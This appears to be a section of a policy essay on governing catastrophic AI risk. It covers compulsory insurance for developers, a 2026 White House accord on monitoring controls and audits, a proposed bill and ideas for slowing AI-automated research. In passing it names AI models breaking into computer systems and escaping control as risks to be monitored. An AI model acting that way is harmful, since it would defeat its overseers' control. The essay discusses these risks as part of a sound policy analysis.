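Compulsory insurance makes an insurer with more money responsible for damage that the developer couldn't cover. In the earlier example, a developer worth $10 billion wouldn't give up $2 billion to wait for tests that cut the chance of a $50 billion accident from 10 to 2 percent. If it had to insure the whole $50 billion, a fair premium would be $5 billion without the tests and $1 billion with them. The developer would then wait, because the $4 billion saved on the premium is more than the $2 billion it would give up.

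This works only if the insurer knows whether the developer has done the tests. If it charged $5 billion either way, the developer would save nothing by testing and would have even less reason to wait than without insurance, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm when the insurer's efforts to limit risk outweigh moral hazard. Insurers can inspect their customers, charge careless ones more, make them bear part of each loss, or refuse to cover them. But critics have documented insurers underpricing risks to win customers or encouraging box-checking meant mainly to avoid liability.

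Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks a broad insurance requirement would be a mistake. Customers already punish developers for ordinary faults, so insurance adds less for those risks. He proposes requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks, with a single specialised insurer covering a few large developers. Ideally, the insurer would be a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders, so each developer would have a financial reason to want the others inspected. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns.

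A mutual of this kind could also protect the companies that own it. If no developer can operate without cover, its owners could charge a new competitor too much or turn it away. They might also agree to be lenient with one another. A government could limit this by appointing some of the directors and guaranteeing entry to any developer that meets published standards.

The insurer also has to be able to pay. A 1957 law requires American nuclear operators to carry insurance and share the cost of a large accident, which together provide about $16 billion. The accident in the example costs three times as much, and worse ones are possible. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* objects that insurance depends on someone being able to pay for the harm afterwards, which is impossible after an existential catastrophe. It calls for licences, tests before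 release and legal authority to stop a developer.

That objection is right about the worst outcomes, but insurance can still help because some of the same precautions also prevent smaller disasters. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) models a race to AGI in which the harm from failure goes far beyond the lost investment and depends on how fast developers move. If insurers could measure that relationship, they could charge more for haste, and insurance would affect pace as well. But they have no record of past catastrophes to measure it with.

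### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agrees to four layers of control, which the law firm Crowell & Moring sets out in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026):

- controls that monitor models during training and use, and stop them from breaking into computer systems
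- an internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, and its only reference to legislation is that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. It also sets no limit on how fast anyone develops AI, so Gan concludes that it won't slow the race. The audits could still reduce risk. In his model, though, if they made safety research more productive, faster development would cancel 26 to 34 percent of the gain.

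The effect of the audits depends on who performs them. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord doesn't create a common auditor appointed by the government or specify a single way of testing. It also doesn't require companies to publish the results. Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO* who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules about who may do the work, but the question is a good one because a company that can choose its auditor and the test, and keep the result private, can easily pass. Crowell & Moring reports that California has since passed laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, and Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill that includes independent evaluation.

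A law could still leave the companies with too much influence. Anthropic has proposed a bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people. The risk would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped control. Developers might pay the evaluators, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, which relies on Politico's reporting. Anthropic calls the proposals sensible and says it has argued for them openly since June.

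Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers have a different complaint. They are unhappy with federal rules that the government worked out with the largest companies and did not publish. Those companies can follow the rules more easily because only they have seen them. A public levy on developers could pay for evaluators without letting each company choose its own.

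Under the accord, the companies meet regularly to set safety standards. These meetings could help them agree on a common pace of development, which in Gan's model lowers the risk far more than audits do. But plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow development. A company worried about these suits has reason to avoid discussing speed at the meetings, so a common pace would probably require a law.

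Fist and colleagues suggest how such a law might begin. The government would first define the point at which AI that automates AI research becomes dangerous. Developers who passed that point would get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing models. This would slow AI development and raise safety's share of resources, and customers could keep using the models they had. Fist and colleagues aren't sure that slowing down would do more good than harm, so they recommend preparing for it now without committing to it. This includes developing technology that would let countries that distrust each other check each other's compliance with an agreement.
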